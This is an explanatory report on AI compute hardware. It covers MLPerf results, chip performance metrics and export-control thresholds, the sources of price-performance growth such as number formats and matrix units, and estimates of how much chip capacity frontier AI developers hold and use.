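Benchmarks can avoid counting operations by measuring how long different machines take to do the same job. In MLPerf Training, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, companies train a specified model to a set quality. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, a German report on the latest round, describes entries with up to 10,240 GB300s from Nvidia, 8,192 TPUv7 chips from Google and 128 Instinct MI355X chips from AMD. But companies choose which tests to enter, and those clusters did not all run the same ones. The only clean comparison of three accelerators used eight of each to adapt an old 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a far smaller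 job than a frontier training run.

Better software also raised performance on unchanged hardware, by about 20% for AMD and by 20% to 85% for Nvidia, depending on the model. The largest gain is almost as big as the gain from a new generation of chip. Nvidia says its new Vera Rubin system was up to twice as fast per GPU as the GB300, according to ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1*, a Russian report on the same round. A comparison between a mature chip and a new one therefore partly reflects how long engineers have worked on the software for each.

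Manufacturers' comparisons are weaker evidence. PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* reports AMD's claim that its MI455X generated up to 30% more text per GPU than Vera Rubin. AMD compared its own laboratory measurement from October 2026 with a result Nvidia had published earlier. SemiAnalysis runs a more independent test on over 1,000 chips, using recorded traffic from coding agents. The test began with Nvidia and AMD hardware, and SemiAnalysis promised to add TPUs later in 2026. It measures inference, so it can't establish how the chips compare in training.

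### Counting bits

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits, while H100-equivalents compare all chips at 8 bits. The GB300 has about the same 8-bit speed as the GB200 but 1.5 times its 4-bit speed, so the two chips are about equal in H100-equivalents, but the GB300's TPP at 4 bits is 1.5 times as high. Which comparison is better for training depends on how much of the arithmetic developers can do at 4 bits without harming the model. H100-equivalents will understate the GB300's advantage for a run that uses 4 bits heavily, and 4-bit TPP will overstate it for a run that stays at 8 bits. For a 16-bit run, an H100-equivalent represents 989 teraFLOP/s, half its 8-bit figure, so using the 8-bit figure would double the estimate.

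Neither measure includes memory, the links between chips or the share of peak that software can reach. These omissions matter for Nvidia's H20, which the company designed to stay within US export limits. Its peak is 148 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, compared with the H100's 989, but its memory is faster, at 4.0 TB/s against 3.35. By the roofline, the H100 is 6.7 times as fast at 1,000 operations per byte, but the H20 is about 20% faster at 10. An export limit based on TPP alone thus restricted China's capacity for pretraining much more than its capacity to generate text.

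The H20 now needs an export licence too. IFP, a US think tank, described the B30A, a smaller Blackwell chip that Nvidia hoped to sell in China, as more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. IFP also said it would exceed the performance thresholds then in force by more than 18 times. Press reports described the B30A as half of a B300, which would give it a memory bandwidth of about 4 TB/s, the same as the H20's. The 12-fold advantage is therefore in arithmetic speed, which would matter a great deal in pretraining but much less in work limited by how fast the chip can read from memory.

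IFP's study of possible H200 exports shows that the number format can affect a policy estimate. It found that unrestricted H200 sales to China would reduce the US advantage in computing power to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and how widely developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic. The H200 has no 4-bit circuits, so wider use of that format would favour countries with Blackwell chips, which do.

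US rules have since added memory bandwidth to the test. To qualify for lighter treatment, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. HBM is made from DRAM, so the second limit would exclude a chip with a modest TPP and very fast HBM. It would not exclude a chip that keeps its data in SRAM, because that chip's DRAM bandwidth could be zero. As critics say, such a chip could outperform its regulatory figures. This matters mainly for inference, though, because a chip with very little memory is a poor choice for training a large model.

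### Epoch's index for inference

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an alternative to FLOP/s for inference. *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) compares chips by modelling memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once while running AI agents, and expresses the result in GB300 equivalents. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, each request in the model comes with 262,000 tokens of earlier text already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. This workload puts severe demands on memory because the chip must store and read a very long cache to process relatively little new text.

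The index's ratios between chips differ greatly from the ratios of their peak performance. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that Epoch rates a GB300 at about 25 H100s for this work, although its 8-bit peak is only 2.5 times as high. Epoch also rates a GB300 at 8 H200s, which implies that an H200 is worth about three H100s, though both have the same arithmetic circuits. Links between chips also affect the rating. A GB300 in a group of 72 is rated about 1.9 times as high as a B300 in a group of eight, even though both use the same generation of silicon.

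A simplified calculation helps explain such large ratios. Suppose a hypothetical model's parameters occupy 500 gigabytes. Eight linked H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 17.5 gigabytes per chip for users' caches. A group of 72 GB300s has 20,736 gigabytes and needs only one copy of the parameters, which leaves 281 gigabytes per chip, 16 times as much. Epoch's calculation also includes bandwidth and computation, but this example shows how the number of users a chip can serve may rise much faster than its speed or total memory.

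Epoch then applied the index to its estimates of chip sales. Li (2026), in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, estimates that the agentic inference capacity of all AI chips sold so far grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Uncertainty about shipments and the mix of chips gives the 4.6-fold estimate a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. Most of the difference between the two growth rates comes from Blackwell, which by mid-2026 supplied about 73% of modelled inference capacity but only half of peak 8-bit capacity. Google's TPUv7 supplied about 14% of the inference capacity.

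Peak performance and useful work diverged most sharply in recent years with a new generation of Nvidia GPUs, because Nvidia changed the balance of memory, networking and arithmetic within a familiar design. The critics expect metrics to fail as unfamiliar designs replace GPUs, but tracking the market share of unconventional chips would not have revealed this divergence.

The ratings are estimates of what the hardware could do, and they don't account for how mature the software is. When Epoch checked the index against the open model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the modelled throughput. The ratios between chips would still hold if every chip fell short by half, but that is an assumption, and a successful check of the ratios would be better evidence. Epoch also expects growth in inference capacity to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those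 sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. Epoch's model gives Vera Rubin only about 2.2 times the capacity per GPU of a GB300.

Nvidia's own figures for inference are much higher. Its article *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) says that Vera Rubin processes up to 30 times as much agentic work per megawatt as the GB300. Nvidia also says that the GB300 can support up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the H200, while Epoch's ratio for those two chips is 8 times per GPU. Nvidia's figures divide by power instead of by chips, and "up to" refers to the most favourable conditions. The required response speed can also change the ratio greatly. In an MLPerf result that Nexithon Technologies describes, a Vera Rubin system produced 48,929 tokens per second for 1,536 simultaneous requests but only 804 for five, although each of the five ran about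 five times as fast. An older system can serve very few users at a response speed it can barely reach, so the newer system's advantage looks huge at that speed.

Forecasts of pretraining compute should not use these inference ratios, because pretraining processes thousands of tokens at once and has no long cache of users' text to read. Peak FLOP/s remains the better guide. A forecaster who assumed that hardware capacity grows 4.6x per year instead of 2.6x would overestimate it 5.5-fold after three years, even if both rates continued.

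Reinforcement learning is different because the model has to generate its own answers. Suppose a developer using H200s spends half its chip time generating answers and half updating the parameters, then moves the same work to as many GB300s. If generation becomes 8 times as fast, as in Epoch's model, and updates become 2.5 times as fast, in line with the 8-bit peak, the job takes 0.5 ÷ 8 + 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.26 of the original time, making it about 3.8 times as fast. Because the peak rises only 2.5 times, utilization rises by about half. The gain would be smaller if the answers were much shorter than the 262,000-token contexts in the index, or if the software fell further short of Epoch's modeled speed on the GB300s than on the H200s.

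## Why does a dollar buy more computation each year, and will it continue?

A dollar buys more computation when the speed of chips rises faster than their price. Nvidia's GB300, which came out in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation. Epoch AI calculates that it has roughly 200 times the performance, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much, a gain of 49% a year over nine years. Performance here is measured in TPP, which doesn't increase when a chip doubles its speed by halving the length of its numbers.

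Manufacturers can repeat some of the changes behind this gain with every new generation of chips. Other changes, such as using fewer bits per number, can happen only a few times. If such limited changes produced much of the past growth, a forecast that extends the trend will be too high.

### Where the extra speed came from

Chips are built from tiny electrical switches called transistors, and smaller transistors let a manufacturer fit more arithmetic units on the same piece of silicon. In Epoch AI's 2023 data on AI chips, the number of transistors per chip doubled every 2.9 years (27% a year), while clock speed showed no significant change. Peak performance within a single number format, 32-bit, grew 35% a year, so the extra transistors could account for about four-fifths of that trend. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024)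 reports similar growth at 16 bits, of 36% a year.

Fitting more transistors on a chip used to make each one much cheaper, but that saving has nearly disappeared. *Defying Moore*, an article on the economics of chip manufacturing, compares transistor costs across successive manufacturing processes, which the industry labels in nanometres (nm). A transistor cost 38% less at 7nm than at 12nm, and another 16% less at 5nm. The step from 5nm to 3nm saved only 4%, because the price of a processed silicon wafer rose by about a quarter, which nearly cancelled the savings from fitting more transistors on it.

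Larger packages have a similar drawback. Manufacturing equipment can print a piece of silicon no larger than 858 square millimetres, and the largest AI chips had reached that limit by 2023. Nvidia got past it with Blackwell by joining two pieces in one GPU. This roughly doubles the speed of each GPU but also takes twice as much silicon, so it improves speed per dollar far less.

Matrix units made a much larger difference. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, explained why in a lecture, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). Before a GPU can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers, which takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on the older manufacturing process he used as a reference. A 16-bit multiplication and addition takes only 1.5 picojoules, so about 95% of the energy goes on overhead. A matrix instruction does 64 of these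 operations at once, using 110 picojoules for the arithmetic and the same 30 for overhead, so each one takes 2.2 picojoules instead of 31.5, a 14-fold saving. Heat limits how much power a chip can use, so a manufacturer can turn much of this saving into speed.

Lower precision also reduces the energy needed for arithmetic. To multiply two numbers, a chip combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, as in long multiplication, so the work grows with the square of the number of bits. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) gives the energy as 3.1 picojoules for multiplying 32-bit whole numbers and 0.2 for 8-bit ones, so using a quarter of the bits cuts the energy about 16-fold.

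Matrix units and shorter number formats arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate in data on finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that moving from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit matrix units gave a combined gain of roughly tenfold, though its detailed comparison gives an average of eightfold. At the usual rate of progress within a single format, a tenfold gain would have taken more than seven years.

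In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) tries to separate the effects for Nvidia's own chips. He compares a 2012 GPU with a Blackwell B200 and finds that performance rose about 5,000-fold in 12 years. The shares in the table come from the logarithms of his factors, whose product is 4,800.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32x | 41% |
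| Instructions that do more work, mainly on matrices | 12.5x | 30% |
| Better manufacturing, from 28nm to 4nm | 3x | 13% |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2x | 8% |
| Two pieces of silicon instead of one | 2x | 8% |

A 5,000-fold gain in 12 years means performance doubled about every year. This is close to Huang's law, the claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of a 25-fold improvement every five years. But both Huang's law and Dally's total are poor guides to training compute. In Dally's total, a 4-bit operation in 2024 counts the same as a 32-bit operation in 2012, and the total includes operations that the newer chip skips. At 8 bits and without skipping zeros, the B200 is about 1,270 times as fast as the 2012 chip, about a quarter of the 5,000-fold gain.

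Dally's threefold figure for manufacturing is better read as the energy that finer manufacturing saved on each operation than as its whole contribution. He measured performance per watt, but better manufacturing also puts more transistors on a chip. If transistor counts doubled every 2.9 years, they rose about 18-fold over the same period. His slides show a 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency, so the newer chip must also use about four times as much power.

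Dally's 2023 version of the breakdown ended one generation earlier, with the H100, and totaled 1,000x. It gave 16x for number formats, 2.5x for manufacturing, and the same factors as the later version for instructions and sparsity. Going from the H100 to the B200 therefore added a factor of 2 from halving the bits per number, 2 from doubling the silicon, and only 1.2 from manufacturing. Nvidia can't rely on halving the bits in every generation, and doubling the silicon raises the cost of each chip.

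### Why precision gains run out

Number formats went from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and only two more would reach a single bit. A chip keeps the speed it gained from each halving, but each halving can contribute to growth only once.

Suppose chip speed grows 1.36x a year within a number format, and developers also halve the bits per number twice over eight years, doubling speed each time. Speed then grows 1.62x a year, or about 47-fold over the period. If developers stay with the shortest format for the next eight years, speed grows only 12-fold. A forecast that extended the earlier rate would be too high by a factor of four, even though chips had kept improving at the same rate within each format.

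The savings also shrink as the numbers get shorter. In the lecture, Dally said that the first two halvings each cut the energy of an operation fourfold and that the third cut it by almost as much, but his total of 32x leaves only a factor of two for the third. One reason the gains shrink is that the energy needed to move a number falls only in proportion to its length. By his 2023 figures, reading 8 bits from a small on-chip memory takes about 1.25 picojoules, six times as much as multiplying two 8-bit numbers. Reducing the energy of multiplication further would therefore save little unless the chip could also use each number more often after reading it.

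Numbers stored in very few bits also need some extra bits to stay accurate. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so Nvidia's NVFP4 format gives each group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per number. A 2-bit format with the same arrangement would take 2.5 bits per number, saving 44% of the space compared with NVFP4 instead of half.

Dally is more optimistic. He said that the step after 4-bit formats would be harder than going from 32 bits to 16, but that there was "still room for a bunch of doublings". He thinks chips can go well below 4 bits, and pointed out that some ways of encoding data use less than one bit per symbol on average. He also said he couldn't discuss some methods because they will appear in future GPUs, so he may know of gains that outsiders can't assess, although he works for the company that would sell them. Encoding numbers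 in less than a bit would probably help more with moving data than with arithmetic, because the chip would have to decode the numbers before multiplying them.

### How soon training can use shorter numbers

A number format that works for running a model may not work for training one. Training makes many tiny corrections to each parameter, and a short format can represent only widely spaced values. Suppose a parameter is 1.0, the next value the format can represent is 1.5, and the correction is 0.001. The chip rounds the result back to 1.0, and the correction is lost. Developers therefore keep a more precise copy of the parameters and use the short format only for the large multiplications, so part of the work doesn't get faster when the number of bits is halved.

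New number formats have taken several years to spread. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) used a language model to search papers and code for the formats used to train 837 notable models, and identified the format for 272 of them. Some developers adopted each of the two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, in its first two years. Each reached half of new models by about the third year and became the default within five. Epoch expects 8-bit training to become standard by around 2028 if it follows the same pattern. As of May 2025, Epoch considered stable 4-bit training an unsolved problem.

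The largest developers probably adopt new number formats sooner. Epoch found that the first models to use a new format were often in the top tenth by training compute for their year. It also understands that the major laboratories already train in 8 bits. But many leading developers no longer publish the format they use, so data on notable models may be late to show a change. Developers also don't always use the faster format their hardware supports. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 16 bits in 2024, although its H100s were twice as fast at 8 bits.

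A new number format raises a chip's peak performance on the data sheet as soon as the chip is on sale, but it raises training compute only when developers can use it without harming the model. This delay affects both the timing and the size of the gains. A forecast based on the 4-bit peak of Blackwell chips assumes that frontier developers can already train stably in that format.

### Does specialisation have a limit?

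In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) made an early case against the belief that new chip designs will keep price-performance rising. They argue that there are only so many ways to arrange a given task on a given number of transistors. Once engineers have found a nearly ideal arrangement, further gains have to come from better transistors. When transistors stop improving too, progress on that task reaches what they call the accelerator wall.

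Researchers used data sheets from more than 2,600 processors to estimate how much faster a chip should get from better transistors alone. They then divided each chip's actual gain by that estimate and attributed the ratio to better design, including software.

Bitcoin-mining chips are the clearest example of specialised chips improving mainly through better transistors rather than better design. They repeat one calculation, so they are about as specialised as a chip can be. Between 2012 and 2016, their speed per unit of area rose 510-fold. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307 and design for only 1.7, with no improvement in the design factor during the last two years of that period. Video-decoding chips became up to 64 times as fast, but the best of them used their transistors no better than the oldest chip in the sample. GPUs running video games became four to six times as fast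 between 2011 and 2017, with design contributing a factor of between 0.95 and 1.44.

Dally's breakdown appears to show the opposite, since he credits manufacturing with a factor of only three out of 5,000. The results differ partly because Fuchs and Wentzlaff count extra transistors as a physical gain and Dally doesn't, and partly because the tasks differ. Neural networks tolerate rounding, so AI chips can save work by using shorter numbers, while a Bitcoin chip has to get every bit of its answer right. In addition, Nvidia's 2012 GPUs were designed for graphics and scientific computing, so engineers had a lot of waste to remove when they adapted them to AI.

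Much of that waste is now gone. Dally says instruction overhead in Nvidia's current GPUs is about 11% of the energy used for arithmetic. Eliminating it would make the arithmetic only about 1.1 times as efficient, compared with the factor of 12.5 that Nvidia has already gained from better instructions. The argument about an accelerator wall may therefore fit the next decade of AI chips better than the last.

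*Defying Moore* agrees that manufacturing contributes less than it used to, but it draws a more hopeful conclusion about design. It estimates that moving a chip from 12nm to 3nm would speed up typical language-model work by at most 2.9 times. The reasoning is that better transistors speed up arithmetic but not external memory. Suppose that a chip spends 64% of its time limited by arithmetic, 26% by memory bandwidth and 10% by delays between steps. If arithmetic becomes 14.5 times as fast and the delays shrink to about 40% of their former length, the new running time is

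0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.26 + 0.10 × 0.4 ≈ 0.34

of the old one, and three-quarters of what remains is waiting for memory. The limit depends on the assumption that memory bandwidth stays the same. In practice manufacturers also add faster memory, and large-batch pretraining depends less on memory than this example does.

According to the article, a 12nm design called Galileo could outperform Nvidia's 7nm A100 and 5nm H100 on AI tasks by moving data more efficiently and leaving out circuits that AI doesn't need. If that is right, chip designers still have plenty of room to improve on current GPUs. But the result comes from modelling, and a finished chip would also need software, networking and a manufacturer willing to build it in volume.

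Dally expects more gains, and suggested in 2024 that better number formats, sparsity and data movement could make hardware about ten times as efficient again. That would sustain the pace of the previous 12 years for little more than three years, or the slower pace of progress within a single number format for nearly eight.

### What the estimates of price-performance measure

Epoch AI has published three main estimates of how fast price-performance grows. They differ in the number formats and chips they cover, and in whether they account for how many of each chip people bought.

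| Estimate | Measure | Chips | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, all GPUs | 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar | 470 models, 2006 to 2021 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| 2022, GPUs used for AI | 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar | 26 of those models | 40% | 2.1 years |
| 2023, AI chips | 32-bit FLOP per dollar over a two-year life | 33 models, 2010 to 2023 | 39% | 2.1 years |
| 2026, chips sold | TPP per dollar spent | 24 models, weighted by spending, 2023 to 2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

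The 2022 estimate gives every GPU model equal weight, regardless of how many were sold. Epoch AI preferred the slower rate for all GPUs to the faster one for GPUs used in AI, because the faster rate may reflect researchers choosing better GPUs over time. The faster rate was also uncertain because it was based on only 26 models, with a 95% interval equivalent to 25% to 57% a year. For only the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month, Epoch found a doubling time of about three years. Earlier researchers using the same 32-bit measure had found doubling times from 1.5 to 4.4 years.

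The 2023 estimate covers chips that people used for AI, but it measures 32-bit arithmetic outside the matrix units, which can give misleading rankings. The chip with the best 32-bit price-performance was an AMD gaming card, the Radeon RX 7900 XTX. At 4 bits, Nvidia's RTX 4090 did about ten times as many operations per dollar. A trend in 32-bit price-performance leaves out the gains from matrix units, which account for much of the speed that AI developers bought.

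The 2026 estimate instead measures how much performance the average dollar bought in each quarter. Epoch AI divides the total TPP of all chips sold by what buyers spent on them. Because it uses TPP, the estimate includes the gains from matrix units but leaves out most of the gain from shorter numbers. For example, if a chip becomes eight times as fast by moving from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit matrix units, its TPP rises only fourfold.

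The estimate of 49% growth a year is weak evidence of an acceleration. Its 90% interval runs from 36% to 66%, which includes the 39% that Epoch found in 2023 with a narrower measure. The estimate also comes from a fitted line, whereas performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, or 40% a year. The fitted rate is higher partly because performance per dollar dipped in mid-2023, when buyers spent heavily on the H100. Without the adjustment for inflation, the fitted rate falls to 45%.

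The difference between these rates compounds over time. After five years, a dollar buys about 4 times as much computation if the rate is 33% a year, or 7 times as much if it is 49%. Across the 2026 interval, the range is 5 to 13 times.

### How product mix changes the average

Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. It changed little for individual chips. The H100's performance per dollar improved by about 25% over the three years, because of modest price cuts and inflation. Almost all of the later growth came from buyers switching to Blackwell. In the second quarter of 2024, the H100 and H200 made up 70% of spending on the chips in Epoch's data. By the end of 2025, their share was 1%, and Blackwell's GB200 and GB300 made up 79%.

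A switch of this kind ends when buyers have replaced the old chips. If all the money spent on the GB200 in late 2025 had gone to the better GB300, the average would have been only 6% higher. A trend fitted to the 18 months of fast growth would project the effect of one change of generation into the future, while a trend fitted to data ending in mid-2024 would leave that effect out.

The average can also change when buyers switch between companies. This table gives Epoch's figures for the fourth quarter of 2025, with each chip's performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price.

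| Chip | Performance per dollar | Spending, billions |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 1.00 | $0.61 |
| GB200 | 1.76 | $15.51 |
| GB300 | 2.33 | $32.03 |
| Trainium2 | 4.38 | $1.34 |
| TPU v6e | 5.88 | $1.63 |
| Others | 2.42 | $9.00 |

To find the average, multiply each chip's performance per dollar by the spending on it, add the results and divide by total spending. This gives 139.8 ÷ 60.12 = 2.32. Now suppose that buyers had spent $10 billion less on the GB300 and $10 billion more on the TPU v6e. Each of those dollars would have bought 5.88 units of performance instead of 2.33, so the average would have been

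(139.8 + 10 × 3.55) ÷ 60.12 ≈ 2.92.

Measured price-performance rises by 25%, even though no chip has become faster or cheaper. At a growth rate of 49% a year, an increase of that size would take about seven months.

Google gets that gain if it buys TPUs instead of GPUs for its own training runs, but a developer that rents TPUs from Google may not. Epoch values Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. Google designs its own TPUs, so Epoch values them at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. A developer that rents them also pays Google's profit, which Epoch's figures leave out. At 2.5 times the price Epoch uses, the TPU v6e would offer 5.88 ÷ 2.5 = 2.35 units per dollar, almost the same as the GB300.

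The number format also has a large effect on these figures. Epoch presumably based the GB300's score of 2.33 on its peak 4-bit speed, which implies a price of $42,000. At 8 bits, the GB300 is about as fast as the GB200, roughly 2.5 times the speed of an H100. Using that speed would imply a price of about $28,000, which is less plausible because the same calculation gives $37,000 for the older GB200. But a developer training at 8 bits doesn't benefit from faster 4-bit circuits. For that developer, the GB300 scores about 1.55, less than the GB200, and the average for the quarter drops from 2.32 to 1.91. Growth since early 2023, measured from the first quarter to the last, would then be 31% a year instead of 40%.

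### Margins and memory

A chip's price covers the cost of making it and the profit of each company that handles it. Epoch says Nvidia's relatively high margins are one reason its chips offer less performance per dollar than Google's or Amazon's. Gross margin is the share of the sale price left after production costs, so a seller that charges 2.5 times its cost has a gross margin of 60%. If a company renting out or reselling Google's TPUs took roughly that margin, the TPUs would lose their advantage in performance per dollar over Nvidia's GB300.

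Lower margins could raise price-performance even if the technology didn't improve. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000, a margin of 75%. If competition forces the margin down to 60%, the price falls to $25,000 and each dollar buys 60% more computation. Like cutting the number of bits, cutting margins can't go on for long, because even selling the chip at cost would improve price-performance only fourfold, about as much as four years of growth at the 2023 rate. There was little sign of such price cuts through 2025. Epoch's estimated price for the H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, or 13%, while much better chips were replacing it.

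Adding memory to chips could lower their price-performance. Over the decade to 2023, the memory capacity of AI chips doubled about every four years, more slowly than their speed. Recent chips have reversed that pattern. The GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, 3.6 times as much as the H100, but is only about 2.5 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic. Buyers are therefore paying for more memory per unit of arithmetic speed. This can be good value for inference, but it lowers the peak FLOP/s that a dollar buys.

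Higher memory prices would also affect some companies more than others. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make, and memory accounts for a third of that. If memory doubles in price, the chip's production cost rises to about $13,300. A company that gets its chips at close to production cost would pay about a third more. If Nvidia sells a similar chip for $40,000 and passes on only the extra $3,300, its customers would pay about 8% more. In this example, higher memory prices would narrow the measured advantage of TPUs over GPUs, even though neither chip had changed.

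Epoch's series would have missed any such change in 2026. It ends in December 2025 because later sales estimates are incomplete, and it holds each chip's price constant except for the H100 and H200. It also leaves out TPUs that Google and Broadcom have recently begun selling directly to outside customers. Those sales could show how much of the TPU's low cost Google and Broadcom pass on to other developers and how much they keep as profit.

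## How much of the growing chip supply goes into training runs?

Even if every AI chip were identical, the largest training run could grow faster or slower than the supply of chips. A developer decides how many of its chips to use in one run and for how long. It also competes for chips with other developers, cloud customers and companies that operate social media feeds.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it grew about 6x. The recent rate is consistent with trends in spending and price-performance. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year, and if each dollar buys 49% more performance each year, the computing power they buy grows 1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5x a year. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant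 and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in volume.

Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips grew about 2.3x a year from 2019. Training compute for frontier language models has grown faster, at 5x a year since 2020. The largest training runs have therefore taken a rising share of the world's chip time (the number of chips multiplied by how long they run).

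### How long the share can rise

If training compute grows 5x a year and supply grows 2.5x, the largest run's share of chip time has to double every year. (This assumes constant utilization.) How long that can go on depends on how large the share is now. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak, that is

5 × 10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.40) ≈ 1.26 × 10^12 chip-seconds,

or 40,000 H100s running for a year. Epoch's figures imply that a little over 5 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2024, the midpoint of the year before Grok 4's release. The run used about 0.75% of that year's chip time. If utilization was really 20%, it used 1.5%.

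| Growth in training compute | Growth in supply | Growth in the run's share | Years from 0.75% to 10% | Years from 0.75% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 2.5x | 2.0x | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| 5x | 3x | 1.7x | 5.1 | 9.6 |
| 4x | 2.5x | 1.6x | 5.5 | 10.4 |
| 6x | 2.5x | 2.4x | 3.0 | 5.6 |

The last column is only a theoretical limit, because no developer could use every chip in the world for a year. The realistic limit depends on how much of the world's capacity one developer can get and how much of that it is willing to use on a single model.

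### Chips sold, installed and used

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but many were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. Even a short delay matters because sales are growing 2.5x a year, or 26% a quarter, so the latest quarter's chips make up about a fifth of all chips ever sold.

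There is little direct evidence on the delay between the sale of chips and their installation. The cloud company CoreWeave said in 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that it took weeks. The full delay may be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers to a server manufacturer, before the cloud company receives anything. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that overheating racks reportedly held up many GB200 installations for months in early 2025. A constant delay lowers installed capacity without changing its growth rate, but if the delay lengthens with a new generation of chips, installed capacity temporarily grows more slowly than sales.

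Installed chips may also sit idle. When Epoch reports how much compute a developer "uses", it means the capacity available to that developer and doesn't model idle time. Working chips can go unused for training if a developer pauses a run over safety concerns.

### How much the frontier developers have

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) published estimates for five leading developers. They cover research, training and inference.

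| Developer | H100-equivalents at end of 2025 | 90% range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | OpenAI's disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts of capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chips, and a rough estimate of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | An OpenAI memo putting Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts |
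| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chips, and a rough estimate of the laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Company statements about the Colossus sites |

Of the large figures, OpenAI's has the best support. Epoch converted the company's power capacity into chips by assuming that it rented the same mix of Nvidia GPUs that Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, Epoch also made an estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, and got 1.64 million chips, within 6% of the first result. For the end of 2024, the same check gave about 506,000 chips, compared with 384,000 from the power-based method.

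Anthropic's figure is less certain because it comes from a competitor's memo to investors and because the memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, while reports put its cloud spending at only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. The estimate depends only weakly on the mix of chips. It would fall by 15% if Amazon's Trainium2 made up 80% of Anthropic's power capacity instead of 20%.

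OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together had about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. That is 22% of the 16 million in operation under the shorter delay, or 30% of the 12 million under the longer one. Epoch AI puts their combined share at 20% to 30%. All five developers together probably had less than half. Google rents out many of its chips, and both Google and Meta use many to choose advertisements and recommend content.

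The leading developers' share of the world's AI computing capacity has been growing. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled each year, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Growth probably remained fast in 2026, when Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was rising 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x.

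AI companies can't keep increasing their share of the chip supply for long either. In one of Epoch's illustrations, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's capacity, and their capacity grows 4x a year while the total grows 3x. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. After that, they can't sustain 4x growth unless the industry speeds up chip production.

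Growing the chip supply faster would be extremely expensive. If price-performance rises 1.49x a year, spending would have to grow about 3.4x a year for supply to grow 5x. Epoch expects annual capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion in 2026, or nearly 1% of world output. Two years of growth at 3.4x would raise it to more than $11 trillion. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some of the cloud companies' capital spending goes towards future leases and power contracts, so the current total overstates what they spend on chips.

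### Inference, experiments and final runs

Developers put only a small part of their capacity into the final training runs of the models they release. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D) in 2025, and gave R&D a larger share in 2024. Anthropic seems to have given R&D a larger share than OpenAI did in 2025. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models that year, 60% of its reported $6.8 billion cloud bill.

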